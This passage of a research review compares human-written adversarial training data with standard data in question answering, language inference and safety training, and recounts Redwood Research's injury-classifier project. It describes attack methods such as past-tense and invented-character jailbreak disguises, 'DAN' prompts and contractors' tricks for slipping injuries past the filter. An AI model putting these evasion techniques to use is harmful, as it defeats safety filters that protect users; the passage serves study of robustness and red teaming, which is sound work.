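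This version of ELECTRA was much harder to fool than the models targeted in the earlier studies. It had been trained on SQuAD, the three collections from *Beat the AI* and machine-written adversarial questions. After checks by three other people, only 1.86% of the adversarial writers' questions were confirmed to have fooled it, compared with 0.63% in the standard condition.

The researchers then trained new ELECTRA models on each set of 2,000 questions. The scores are F1, and those in the last row come from the same group of out-of-domain datasets that Kaushik and colleagues used.

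| Test | Standard questions | Adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| Beat BiDAF | 43.5 | 53.0 |
| Beat BERT | 28.3 | 34.2 |
| Beat RoBERTa | 21.1 | 26.9 |
| Out-of-domain datasets | 52.0 | 58.8 |

Training on the adversarial questions improved scores by 6 to 10 points on every test except SQuAD. Few of these questions had fooled the model, so the ones that did can hardly explain the improvement. People seem to write more useful questions when they are trying to fool the model, even if it can answer them. They took only slightly longer, a median of 61.5 seconds per question compared with 57.2.

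The other conditions also suggest that the number of successes is a poor guide to the value of training data. In 15 of them, people tried to beat ELECTRA while a second model suggested questions, and sometimes answers too. Their success rates ranged from 2.25% to 9.53%, all higher than without suggestions. But training on any of these 15 sets gave a lower out-of-domain score than the 58.8 from training on the unassisted questions. Some of the sets did better on the hardest adversarial tests, with a best score of 40.3 on the questions that beat BERT. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of success, because a model drafted many of the questions, but choosing a set by its success rate would still have led to worse results on unfamiliar material.

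The two randomized studies agree that trying to fool a model matters more than succeeding, but they disagree about whether adversarial questions are better than standard ones outside the setting in which people wrote them. The 2021 result from Bartolo and colleagues is best compared with the random adversarial questions of Kaushik and colleagues, since both include failed attempts. In the BERT experiment of Kaushik and colleagues, ELECTRA averaged 34.5% exact match after training on those questions and 35.9% after training on standard ones. Bartolo and colleagues instead found that adversarial questions raised F1 by 6.8 points.

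Training set size may be part of the explanation. Bartolo and colleagues note that adversarial data tends to help most when training data is scarce, perhaps because adversarial questions are more varied. A set of 2,000 standard questions may cover too few kinds of question, a problem that largely disappears with 11,300.

The strength of the target model may matter too. The writers facing BERT in the earlier experiment succeeded with more than a quarter of their questions, so they could earn money by repeating whatever worked. Writers who almost never beat ELECTRA had no successful approach to repeat and may have tried a wider range of ideas. The passages also differed, since Kaushik and colleagues trained only on those for which someone had fooled the target, while Bartolo and colleagues had no such rule. Neither team tested these explanations.

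Neither study shows how much its results depend on who wrote the questions. Kaushik and colleagues trained each model ten times, but always on questions from the same groups of people. Bartolo and colleagues collected each set of 2,000 questions only once. Different workers might have found other weaknesses or written better standard questions, and repeated training runs can't measure that effect.

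The experiments also tested only models from 2018 to 2020, and only on selecting an answer from a short passage. Writers attacked each target model for one round, which Wallace and colleagues consider too short for the benefits of adversarial data to appear.

### Adding the questions to existing data

Most developers already have standard data and would add adversarial questions to it, not train on them alone. In *Beat the AI*, training on adversarial questions alone hurt performance on ordinary questions, but adding them to standard data did not. RoBERTa's F1 on SQuAD was 86.3 after training on all of SQuAD and 86.5 after the researchers added the questions that had beaten RoBERTa. Its score on the test set for those adversarial questions rose from 26.7 to 45.9. Bartolo and colleagues did not report how adding the questions affected scores on DROP or Natural Questions.

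Kaushik and colleagues tested this on all twelve out-of-domain datasets. They started from the 23,100 existing questions that their targets had trained on and added each set of 11,300 in turn. The table gives average exact match.

| Training data | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Existing questions | 20.2 | 46.6 |
| Plus questions that fooled BERT | 29.3 | 42.2 |
| Plus random adversarial questions | 33.6 | 47.0 |
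| Plus standard questions | 35.4 | 47.7 |

All three additions improved BERT substantially, and the gaps between them were smaller than when it trained on the new questions alone. The advantage of standard questions over successful attacks fell from 9.8 points to 6.1, and their advantage over random adversarial questions fell from 3.0 to 1.8. RoBERTa's results were mixed. The average gap between standard questions and successful attacks barely changed, and on SQuAD it grew from 6.4 points to 8.4.

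Adding the successful attacks lowered RoBERTa's average on the twelve unfamiliar datasets by 4.4 points. Its scores fell on ten of them, including from 39.7% to 28.2% on SearchQA and from 74.4% to 61.3% on Relation Extraction. A RoBERTa trained on only 11,300 of the existing questions, with no additions, still averaged 44.3%. The successful attacks evidently caused new failures, since adding the same number of standard questions instead raised the average slightly.

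Developers could easily have missed this. RoBERTa's exact-match score fell only from 73.5% to 72.6% on a test set from the same source as the existing questions, and it rose by 9 to 12 points on the three adversarial collections. Someone who tested only on these sets would have concluded that the new data had made the model more robust with almost no loss of accuracy on familiar questions.

Bartolo and colleagues may have seen no harm on SQuAD because adversarial questions made up about a tenth of their combined training set, compared with a third in Kaushik and colleagues' experiment. Another possible explanation is that SQuAD was the familiar test in their study, and RoBERTa kept its score on the familiar test in both studies. The random adversarial questions did no harm on average even at a third of the data, so it appears safer to add failed attempts along with successful ones.

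### Equal-size comparisons in safety training

Companies train chatbots on a different kind of adversarial data. In red teaming, people try to make a model produce harmful replies, and developers then train it to reply safely to the same requests. *TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared seven such datasets by training Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, on 3,000 examples from each. One of the seven came from crowdworkers who tried to draw harmful replies out of language models in conversation.

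The researchers tested the models with seven collections of harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful if another language model gave the reply the worst score for harm on a five-point scale. Without safety training, an average of 38% of attacks succeeded. Training on the crowdworkers' data lowered this only to 32%, and it gave the weakest protection of any dataset on six of the seven tests. Training on harmful requests that real users had sent to ChatGPT lowered the average to 17%, and training on the researchers' own machine-written dataset lowered it to 7%.

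These figures are weak evidence against using human attackers, because the safe replies came from different sources. Wu and colleagues used their own method to write new replies to the real users' requests and the machine-written requests, but kept the replies that came with the crowdworkers' data. The crowdworkers may have written good attacks that older models answered badly. One of the seven tests came from the researchers' own dataset, which gave that dataset an advantage on that test. No model was trained on the same number of ordinary requests, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the adversarial content contributed.

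A smaller experiment in the same study holds more of these factors constant, although software, not people, produced the attacks. Wu and colleagues disguised one set of harmful requests in different ways before training. When they put every request into the past tense, the success rate of past-tense attacks fell from 41% to 12%, but attacks in the voice of an invented character succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 44% before any safety training. When they instead spread the same requests across six kinds of disguise, including these two, the rates fell to 3% for past-tense attacks and 9% for invented-character attacks.

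The narrow training carried over to some other attacks. On a collection of "DAN" prompts, which tell a chatbot to act as a version of itself without rules, the success rate fell from 49% to 30% after training on past-tense requests alone, and to 20% after training on the mixture.

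## Twenty rounds with and without a model in the loop

Most studies of human-written adversarial data stop after four rounds or fewer. Wallace and colleagues ran twenty, because a short study can't show whether repeated attacks eventually cover everything a task requires. They made this feasible by having everyone write about the same ten paragraphs.

The task was again language inference, and three groups of writers worked in parallel. The standard group wrote without a model to fool, the static group tried to fool a fixed model, and the dynamic group tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round and 11,000 over the twenty rounds, or about 1,100 per paragraph.

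The researchers removed 21 of the 1,000 new statements that experts had written about the same paragraphs without a model, and used the other 979 as the test. People got 93.2% right, so some of the statements are probably ambiguous, and a model that scored 93% would do as well as a person.

Nobody had selected these statements for fooling a particular model, so the target model didn't start from the artificial zero that makes many of the earlier scores hard to interpret. The statements may still favor the two adversarial groups, because people who study language models know what such models find difficult and may have written trickier statements than an ordinary user would.

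### The crossover after round four

For the first four rounds, the standard statements were the best training data. Their benefit then leveled off, and the adversarial data overtook them. After round 20, the model trained on the dynamic group's statements scored 84.4%. Wallace and colleagues report that it made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on standard data, which must have scored about 79%.

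The model trained on the dynamic data got about 153 of 979 statements wrong, and the model trained on the standard data got about 207 wrong. People would get about 67 wrong. The dynamic data therefore closed a little over a third of the gap between the standard model and human performance.

Wallace and colleagues checked their comparisons with McNemar's test, which uses only the statements that one model got right and the other got wrong, and tests whether they split more unevenly than chance would explain. The difference between the dynamic and standard groups is clearly significant. Even if the two models had no errors in common, the least favorable case, a split of 207 to 153 would come up by chance less than 1% of the time. But the test accounts only for chance in the choice of test statements. Each group wrote its data once, and other writers might have produced a larger or smaller gap.

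If the experiment had ended after three rounds, as the one by Nie and colleagues did, it would have been evidence for standard data.

Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much as a standard one, so an equal-cost comparison would be ten dynamic rounds against twenty standard ones. The dynamic group would probably still do better, since the standard data had stopped helping much long before round 20. But the cost difference may grow. Kiela and colleagues expect adversarial examples to become more expensive in later rounds, because writers fail to fool the model more often as it improves.

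### What happened to the fooling rate

The fooling rate fell over time in the dynamic group and stayed roughly constant in the static group. Earlier studies also reported falling rates, but they lacked the static control group that Wallace and colleagues used. The static writers also had twenty rounds to improve or tire, and had to keep finding new things to write about ten paragraphs. Their success rate hardly changed, so retraining is the most likely reason for the fall in the dynamic group.

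The static writers could also keep using a trick that fooled the model in round 1, since it would still work in round 20, whereas the dynamic writers had to look for a new trick once their model had learned to handle the old one. This may be why the dynamic data turned out better.

The falling rate applies only to paragraphs the model had already trained on. Nobody measured how easily the same writers could have fooled it on a new one.

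### Why standard data might lead at first

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) offers one theoretical explanation for the crossover. It analyzes a very simple model that learns a dividing line between two classes, with hard examples close to the line and easy ones far from it. In this model, developers who can keep only some of their examples should keep the easy ones when data are scarce and the hard ones when data are abundant. Roughly speaking, a few easy examples are enough to show where the line runs, and more of them after that mostly repeat what the model has learned.

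*Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves a related result for linear models with plentiful data. When such a model trains on all the data, its error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as much data. With a suitable selection of the hardest examples, the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples, so ten times as much data is enough.

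These results concern selection from an existing pool, in models far simpler than a language model, so they can't explain why the crossover came after round four. They are also hard to reconcile with the second randomized study of question answering, in which Bartolo and colleagues found adversarial questions more useful than standard ones with only 2,000 of each. That is slightly fewer than the 2,200 statements each group here had written by the end of round four, so a shortage of data alone evidently doesn't make standard data the better choice.

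To find an explanation, Wallace and colleagues measured several properties of the statements. The dynamic group's statements were harder than the standard ones, more varied in vocabulary and sentence structure, and had fewer accidental clues to the label. These differences would explain the leveling off, because a person with no model to fool can write the obvious things about a paragraph, and by the thousandth statement those will have come up many times.

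The measurements don't establish which of these properties helped, because all of them differed at once. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of generating artificial attacks. It found that the attacks' success rate, the accuracy of their labels and their resemblance to human attacks all failed to predict which method would best protect a model against later human attacks. Variety may be a better guide, but testing that would require collections that differ in variety and little else.

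### Training a different type of model

Wallace and colleagues tested whether data collected against one model is useful only to that model. They used each group's statements to train ALBERT, which has a different architecture from the model the writers had attacked.

| Training data | ALBERT's accuracy | Errors out of 979 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.1% | 165 |
| Static | 84.6% | 151 |
| Dynamic | 85.8% | 139 |

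The order is as expected if the benefit carries over to ALBERT, but the differences are smaller. ALBERT made 16% fewer errors with the dynamic data than with the standard data, while the original type of model made 26% fewer. Some of the benefit may therefore have been specific to the model under attack. But ALBERT was also the stronger model, and may have had less to learn from the harder statements. With standard data alone, it scored about four points higher than the original model, which is most of what the original model gained from twenty rounds of dynamic attacks.

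The gap between static and dynamic data is only 12 statements. Under McNemar's test, that gap would be significant only if exactly one of the two models was right on fewer than about 38 statements, and models trained on different data usually disagree on more than that. The evidence for retraining the target after every round is therefore weaker than the evidence for having a target at all. Taken at face value, the figures in the table show that a fixed target was enough to produce more than half of ALBERT's improvement.

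### No improvement on other passages

Wallace and colleagues also ran two existing tests whose passages were unrelated to the ten paragraphs. One was the "mismatched" part of MNLI, whose genres don't appear in MNLI's training examples. The other was HANS, which tests whether a model labels a statement as following from a passage because the statement reuses the passage's words. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't entail "The doctor paid the actor".

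Training on any of the three groups' data barely changed the model's performance on either test. Wallace and colleagues give no figures, so the results may have differed slightly, but there was no sign of the large advantage seen on the ten paragraphs. The experiment therefore shows a gain on new statements about familiar text but gives no reason to expect one on unfamiliar text.

This raises doubt about the role of shortcuts. If the dynamic data had taught the model to rely less on superficial clues in general, its performance on HANS should have improved, unless the model already did well on it. The model may instead have mostly learned about the ten paragraphs. With 1,100 labeled statements on each, it could learn which claims about a paragraph are true in many different wordings, and a more varied collection would cover more of these wordings. That would produce a large gain on the expert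 test and none elsewhere.

Such a gain would still help a developer whose system only handles a fixed set of documents, such as a company's rules on expenses. The adversarial data also did no visible harm on the two outside tests, whereas in the study by Kaushik and colleagues, adding successful attacks to the training data lowered RoBERTa's average on twelve unfamiliar datasets.

### Whether this answers the one-round study

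Wallace and colleagues argue that earlier studies stopped too soon, and their results from the first four rounds support this claim. But the two experiments differ in several ways besides the number of rounds.

Kaushik and colleagues built their BERT training sets from about 11,300 questions each, almost exactly the size of each group's final collection here, but their examples were spread over far more text. Standard writers have little reason to repeat themselves when they contribute three questions about each of several thousand passages. Here they contributed about 1,100 statements per paragraph, which made repetition hard to avoid. Performance with standard data may have leveled off after round four because there were only ten paragraphs. If so, standard data would keep improving models for much longer in an ordinary dataset.

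The task may also matter. In language inference, the wording of a statement often reveals its label, and writing to fool a model can remove some of those clues. Selecting an answer from a passage offers different shortcuts, so adversarial writing may have less to fix. Yet Bartolo and colleagues found a clear advantage for adversarial questions in that same task after a single round, without concentrating the questions on a few passages. Neither the task nor the number of rounds can therefore fully explain the results.

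The two studies probably disagree mostly because they used different kinds of test. Wallace and colleagues found the dynamic group's advantage after twenty rounds on a kind of test that Kaushik and colleagues didn't run, and the advantage disappeared on outside tests. Kaushik and colleagues found that training on adversarial questions usually helped on other people's adversarial datasets, but that standard questions did better across a wider range of outside tests. Across the two studies, adversarial data beat standard data on unfamiliar material mainly when that material was itself adversarial.

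A related experiment shows how much the choice of test alone can matter. In *Effects of Human Adversarial and Affable Samples on BERT Generalization*, Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023) trained BERT to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They kept the training set at 2,000 film reviews but varied how many negative reviews were near-copies of positive ones, with a few words changed to reverse the meaning. People had made these edits without trying to fool a particular model, so they aren't adversarial in this report's sense, though they resemble the label-flipping edits in the hate speech studies. The first column gives the number of near-copies for every ten positive reviews.

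| Near-copies per ten positive reviews | Edited film reviews | Amazon reviews | Yelp reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.5% | 88.2% | 90.0% | 73.0% |
| 1 | 89.2% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 77.8% |
| 3 | 89.3% | 88.7% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| 9 | 92.9% | 86.9% | 87.0% | 70.4% |

Accuracy on edited film reviews like those in the training data kept rising as the number of edited reviews used in training grew. On Amazon and Yelp reviews, training on a few edited reviews made almost no difference, and training on many lowered accuracy. The figures for tweets vary a lot between training runs. Someone who tested only on edited film reviews would therefore recommend training on as many edited reviews as possible, even though the other tests favor using very few.

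### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A new study could randomly assign writers to the same three groups for twenty rounds, with half of each group working on ten passages and the other half on several thousand. Both halves would write the same total number of examples. Experts would write one test about the training passages and another about new passages of the same kind, and the researchers would also test the models on existing datasets. Running the study for both language inference and question answering would show whether the results depend on the task.

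If the number of rounds explains the disagreement, the dynamic group should start behind and then overtake the standard group on the new passages too, however many passages the writers have. If crowding explains it, the dynamic group should overtake the standard group when writers have ten passages, but much later or never when they have thousands. If the kind of test explains it, the dynamic group should do better on familiar passages but not on unfamiliar ones, in both tasks.

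Part of this would take little work. Experts could write a few hundred statements about ten new paragraphs, and researchers could then use them to test models trained on the three existing collections. That wouldn't settle everything, but it would show whether the advantage holds on new passages when the style of the test stays the same. HANS and MNLI differ from the original test in both passages and style.

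### Later work

Nobody seems to have repeated the twenty-round comparison with human writers, though the later projects extend parts of the idea. In 2022, Shirali and colleagues knew of no study with more rounds. They had also proved that further rounds may bring no benefit after the third. Their proof concerns the worst case and very low error rates, so it need not conflict with an advantage that emerged only after the fourth round. A model that still gets 15.6% of statements wrong, when people get 6.8% wrong, has plenty of ordinary errors left to fix.

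Sinha and colleagues tested whether one round of human attacks could replace several. They trained a text generator on the round 1 attacks from *Adversarial NLI* and had it write similar ones, often by recombining phrases from the originals. With only the human attacks, their BERT classifier scored 32.5% on round 2 and 29.4% on round 3, no better than guessing. Adding the imitations raised these scores to 43.4% and 40.2%, although the training data included nothing from either round. Artificial attacks that were not modeled on the human examples made the classifier less robust.

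This suggests that the first round contained information the model hadn't learned from the original examples. But the later attacks had already been written against other models, and nobody attacked the improved classifier. Some of the gain may also come from the wording of the statements. The version of RoBERTa that never saw the passages did slightly better than this on both rounds after training on all the adversarial data, so a model can reach this level from the statements alone.

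Other researchers have replaced the human attackers with software. *PeerReveal* (2026) describes a detector for AI-written peer reviews and compares adversarial training data with an equal amount of ordinary data, a control that many human studies lack. The detector's F1, averaged over three classes, was 71.0 before the last stage of training. Extra ordinary machine-written text raised it only to 72.4, a small gain like that from extra standard statements after round four. The same amount of text from a generator trained to produce adversarial text raised it to 81.2.

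For image classifiers, *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) compares training on a fixed set of generated images with training on images generated along the way to target the model's current weaknesses. On a test with 100 kinds of object, the targeted images reached the same accuracy with 7.5 times less data, but selecting too strictly for difficulty made the results worse.

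The closest successor in language inference is *Learning What to Fail On* (2026), which automates the whole cycle. Its software generates statements that the current model gets wrong, sorts the failures into types and learns which types are most worth training on. After retraining, it scores each choice by the improvement on validation data, minus penalties for the cost of the data and for anything the model has forgotten. The people in the twenty-round experiment simply had an incentive to find whatever would fool the model next.

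## How hard people find it to break a retrained model

Wallace and colleagues tested every model on the same expert statements, so their results show how many of those statements each model got right, but not how long someone would need to find others that it gets wrong. Measuring that requires people to attack the retrained model itself, which is a stricter test because they can drop the tricks that no longer work.

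### What has to stay the same

The result of a new attack also depends on the attackers' skill, tools and practice. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022), by a team that entered a question-writing contest, suggests that trial runs help writers form hunches about a model's weaknesses. The choice of text may also matter. The team's questions fooled the model 8 times out of 23 on sports passages and 5 times out of 7 on literature, but these samples are small.

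A fair comparison also gives each attacker the same number of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that gave one method of attacking a chatbot 392 tries per request and another method only one. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 tries will produce at least one harmful reply 98% of the time, so the comparison provided little evidence about which method was better.

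Finally, a fair comparison of success rates requires judges to make each kind of error equally often on every model. Chouldechova and colleagues show that reported success rates could be 46% for one model and 60% for another even if half of the attacks on each really succeed and the judges are right 80% of the time about both. This happens if the judges recognize 76% of the real successes on the first model and count 16% of the failures as successes, but recognize 90% of the real successes on the second and count 30% of the failures as successes. Such differences are likely when cases are ambiguous, and attackers may turn to ambiguous cases once clear ones stop working.

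### A filter for injuries

Ziegler and colleagues controlled most of these factors. Their program took three sentences of fan fiction and generated a fourth. A classifier estimated the chance that the new sentence introduced an injury, and if the estimate was too high, the program generated another. The researchers defined an injury as any harm to a living person or animal at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, on the most natural reading of the text. They also counted illness, death, and revelations that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed.

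The researchers trained a baseline classifier on ordinary story snippets and then added three kinds of adversarial data:

- For the manual attacks, contractors wrote stories while watching the classifier's score. They could submit one if the score dropped below 5% and they believed that it still contained an injury.
- For the paraphrases, the language model GPT-3 reworded the manual attacks, and people labeled the versions that got past the classifier.
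- For the tool-assisted rewrites, contractors edited a snippet that already contained an injury. Software highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements, ranked by how far each would lower it.

Whenever they added adversarial snippets, the researchers removed the same number of ordinary ones, so every version trained on 166,210 snippets.

| Version | Adversarial snippets in training | Injuries missed in ordinary text | Harmless ordinary text rejected |
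|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 2 of 2,447 | 25.5% |
| Plus manual attacks | 1,492 | 3 of 2,447 | 27.0% |
| Plus paraphrases | 14,006 | 2 of 2,447 | 27.8% |
| Plus tool-assisted rewrites | 18,910 | 2 of 2,447 | 24.5% |

The baseline makes this an equal-size comparison, which most studies of fresh attacks lack. But the baseline's ordinary snippets ended with machine-written sentences, and the study had no group of people who wrote stories without trying to fool a classifier. The study therefore can't separate the effect of trying to fool the classifier from other differences between the two kinds of text.

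### Attack times before and after retraining

For the main timing test, contractors attacked all four versions with the tools over 14 days. Each contractor got the versions in random order, switched versions from day to day and spent at least three days on each. The versions had slightly different passing scores, so the interface rescaled them all to look like 5% to help hide which version was in use. Contractors clocked in and out, and the software clocked them out after five idle minutes. Two other contractors checked each attack, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers divided the total time spent on each version by the number of confirmed successes.

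Each version took longer to break than the one before. A smaller experiment compared attacks with and without the tools. The table gives the average minutes per successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Baseline | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| With the tools | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |
| Without the tools | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |

Retraining doubled the time people needed to break the model with the tools and multiplied it by 2.2 without them, although the second figure could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.5. Attackers' scores against offensive-language classifiers had also fallen after retraining.

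The attack software offset most of the time that retraining had added. People using it broke the final version in 26 minutes, not much longer than the 20 minutes that people without it needed to break the baseline. A developer who timed only unaided attackers would have to repeat the test whenever better attack software came out.

### Results on ordinary text

Adversarial training made no measurable difference to the model's performance on ordinary text. Ziegler and colleagues tested all four versions on 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 contained injuries, and each version missed two or three. With so few misses, the test could hardly have detected a change. If a version missed two, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.3%. The researchers also compared the versions at looser settings, where misses were more common, and again found no meaningful difference.

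The baseline and the final version each missed two injuries, one of which was the same. The final version caught a clear mention of a death that the baseline had missed. But it missed a remark the baseline had flagged, "didn't look so good last time I saw you", which might only mean that the character was drunk. One change in each direction could easily be due to chance.

The low miss rate came mostly from a very strict threshold. The program rejected any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of injury, which ruled out about a quarter of harmless text in every version. This does little harm in a story generator, because the program can write another sentence. Readers comparing filtered and unfiltered sentences preferred the filtered ones slightly less than half the time. A chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would leave those users without an answer.

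Adversarial training didn't raise the rate of false alarms, although it had in the study by Dinan and colleagues. One reason may be that the classifier was also trained on many harmless snippets in the same adversarial style. People labeled only 46% of the manual attacks, 21% of the paraphrases and 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites as injurious.

### Whether the remaining failures were new

The researchers saved the attacks that succeeded against each version and tested all four versions on them. The final version caught most of the attacks that had beaten earlier ones. But the attacks that beat the final version worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so most of the remaining failures came from weaknesses the model already had, not from the retraining.

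This evidence is stronger than it may look, because the test attacks were chosen for beating the final version of the model, which makes its failures look newer than they are.

But the test covers only missed injuries. The attackers started from text that contained an injury, so they couldn't find harmless text that the final version had begun to block. The four versions were also closely related, since they started from the same pretrained model and adversarial snippets made up only 11% of the final version's training data. Heavier retraining might have caused more new failures.

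### How serious the failures were

The attacks on later versions tended to involve milder injuries. One researcher rated the severity of ten attacks on each version from 1 to 10, without knowing which version each attack had succeeded against, and those on later versions scored somewhat lower on average. In the worst-rated attack on the baseline, a character tells another to look at his hand and adds, "It's your only one!" In the worst-rated attack on the final version, a woman in the afterlife sees her father there, which implies that he has died too.

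But the contractors' attacks made the classifier look more robust than it was. Using the same tools, a researcher found a much clearer failure in about an hour. The prompt describes a quiet scene with flowers. In the next sentence, a man's heart explodes and he dies instantly, and the same sentence then moves on to camouflaged ships and espionage. Ziegler and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the researchers using different search strategies from the contractors.

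A labeling mistake also made the results less clear. The people checking the test attacks were supposed to have an "Unsure" option, but because of a misunderstanding with the labeling company they could answer only "Yes" or "No", so many borderline attacks were counted as injuries. In one, a woman who has just cut someone's throat tells her companion that he "made it look so damned easy yesterday". The checkers disagreed about 10.2% of the adversarial examples, compared with 0.4% of ordinary snippets. Attacks on the final version seem to have been borderline more often, so counting only clear injuries would probably have shown that attack time more than doubled.

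In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler said he regretted the broad definition of injury. He would have preferred to train the classifier on a wide set of injuries and test it on a narrower set of clear ones, which would have left a margin of safety.

### Redwood Research revises its account

Redwood Research, the nonprofit lab that ran the project, first presented the results in an upbeat blog post. A month after calling them "a little bit disappointing" in the interview, Ziegler published a correction under the username dmz, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022). In it, he calls the tone of the first post "too positive" and regrets giving a misleading impression. The project had aimed for a classifier that let through no injuries that anyone could find, and it fell well short. He adds that this doesn't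 prove the method can't work, because mistakes in the training process could explain the result.

In a follow-up test reported in the correction, the classifier marked more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted rewrites as harmless at an ordinary cutoff of 50%, although people had labeled most of them as injurious. At the strict cutoff of about 0.2%, it had caught nearly all of the injuries in this kind of text. Training had therefore raised the scores of these injuries just enough to pass the strict cutoff, and the classifier still rated almost all of them as probably harmless. Ziegler attributes this to the model being too small to learn much from about 6,000 examples.

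Redwood's Nate Thomas also found a variant of the exploding-heart sentence, with exploding eyes instead, in about 40 minutes. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. Contractors needed an average of 26 minutes to find much milder failures in the same version, so serious ones were not much harder to find. But nobody timed a search for equally serious failures in the baseline, where they may have been even easier to find.

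In a comment on the post, Quintin Pope described giving Thomas's example to GPT-3, which missed the injury when asked directly but found it when told to go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that another model's success was unsurprising because the attack had targeted Redwood's classifier. The real question, Thomas wrote, was how easily someone could break GPT-3 with the same tools.

dmz also suspects that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning the telltale signs of the contractors' attacks. Many contractors had found a simple trick and used it again and again. Surge AI, a company that supplied some of them, describes two such tricks. One was to state that something must happen to prevent an injury and then that it didn't happen. The other was to use poetic language, such as "wine-colored wetness" for blood. A classifier could block many attacks of the second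 kind by becoming wary of florid prose, without getting any better at recognizing injuries.

The longer attack times don't rule this out. Attacks took longer both with and without the tools, but the final version had trained on both kinds. Researchers could test the suspicion by writing harmless sentences in the same florid style and checking whether the final version rejects far more of them than the baseline does.

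Redwood drew two practical lessons. One was to retrain after each of many small batches of attacks, so that a trick would stop working before contractors had used it hundreds of times. The other was to reward attackers for attacks that described serious injuries, because contractors had been told to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and this led them to borderline cases.

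### Fresh attacks on question-answering models

In a second set of attack results, from a study of question answering, human-written data made less difference than machine-written questions modeled on it. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) compares four versions of RoBERTa. One was trained only on SQuAD, and another was also trained on the 30,000 adversarial training questions from *Beat the AI*. For the other two, the researchers trained a text generator on SQuAD and adversarial questions and had it write many more. Six question-answering models then checked the answers. The researchers kept a question if at least five models agreed with the intended answer, corrected the answer if at least two agreed on another one, and otherwise usually discarded the question.

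Each writer faced one of the four versions, chosen at random, and wasn't told which. Writers earned 20 cents per question and another 50 cents for each confirmed success, and could submit up to 50 questions. An expert checked every apparent success. The passages were new to all four versions.

| Training data | Fooling rate, average of writers | Fooling rate, all questions | Minutes per success |
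|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 20.7% | 21.4% | 7.6 |
| Plus human adversarial questions | 17.6% | 15.5% | 10.3 |
| Plus 314,811 synthetic questions | 8.8% | 6.7% | 28.0 |
| Plus another 1.5 million synthetic questions | 12.3% | 9.2% | 15.4 |

The first column of rates weights every writer equally, so a few prolific writers don't dominate. The last column divides the average time per question by the fooling rate for all questions.

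The study's main result, the fall from 17.6% to 8.8%, measures what the synthetic questions added, because the version at 17.6% had already trained on the human-written questions. Training on the human-written questions lowered the rate only from 20.7% to 17.6%. With 33 writers attacking one version and 40 the other, a gap of that size could be chance.

The stored test, made up of old questions that had beaten RoBERTa, greatly overstated how well the human-written data protected against new attacks and understated how well the synthetic questions did. The human-written data doubled the F1 score on this test from 26.4 to 53.1, partly because the questions had been chosen for fooling a model trained on SQuAD. The first set of synthetic questions then raised the score only to 58.0, yet halved the fooling rate.

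The synthetic questions came from a generator trained on human attacks, but the study doesn't show how much those attacks contributed. Nobody attacked a version trained on an equal number of synthetic questions modeled on ordinary ones, so some of the benefit may have come from quantity alone. Quantity can't explain all the results, though, because the version trained on the most synthetic questions was easier to fool than the one trained on fewer. The two did about equally well on stored attacks.

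Writers also worked faster against the version with the most synthetic questions, taking 85 seconds per question instead of 113, so the time per success was 45% shorter, a larger difference than the fooling rates alone suggest. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo and colleagues recommend measuring time per confirmed success because it combines how quickly people write with how often they succeed.

### What a doubling of effort is worth

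The value of a longer attack time depends on how many people attack the model and how much harm one success does. Suppose each attacker gives up after ten minutes and is equally likely to succeed at any moment until then. The table shows the chance that at least one of them breaks the injury classifier, using the average attack times with the tools.

| Number of attackers | Baseline (13 minutes) | Final version (26 minutes) |
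|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 32% |
| 5 | 98% | 85% |
| 10 | More than 99.9% | 98% |

The doubling helps against one casual attacker but makes almost no difference against ten. If the first to succeed can share the method, the others no longer need to search for one. People attacking current language models can share prompts this way.

Doubling the time needed for each successful attack helps more when harm builds up case by case. If each successful attack on a comment filter lets through one abusive message, and attackers spend the same total time as before, half as many messages get through. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, the time per success would have to be far longer. Starting from 13 minutes, it would take about 13 doublings to reach a year of full-time work. The first doubling used 18,910 adversarial snippets, and nobody knows whether the next would need fewer or more.

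Real attackers may also be slower than Redwood's contractors, who saw the classifier's exact score after every change. A company can hide the score and block accounts that keep testing the filter, but these measures don't prevent accidental failures. Ziegler and colleagues estimate that about 3 in 100,000 sentences that passed the baseline filter contained an injury, compared with about 2 in 100,000 for the final version, a difference well within the margin of error. A service that published a million sentences would include about 20 or 30 with an injury even if nobody attacked it.

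## Tests of whether a repair exposes old failures or creates new ones

Redwood's contractors took longer to find a failure after each round of retraining, but they kept finding them. A developer deciding whether to continue retraining needs to know whether it exposed failures the model already had or created new ones.

### Comparing the old model with the new one

A developer can first test the old model on the inputs that the new model gets wrong, as Ziegler and colleagues did with the injury classifier. This check covers only the failures that attackers found. To look for damage elsewhere, the developer can collect inputs that the old model got right and run them on the new model and on a control model retrained on the same amount of ordinary data.

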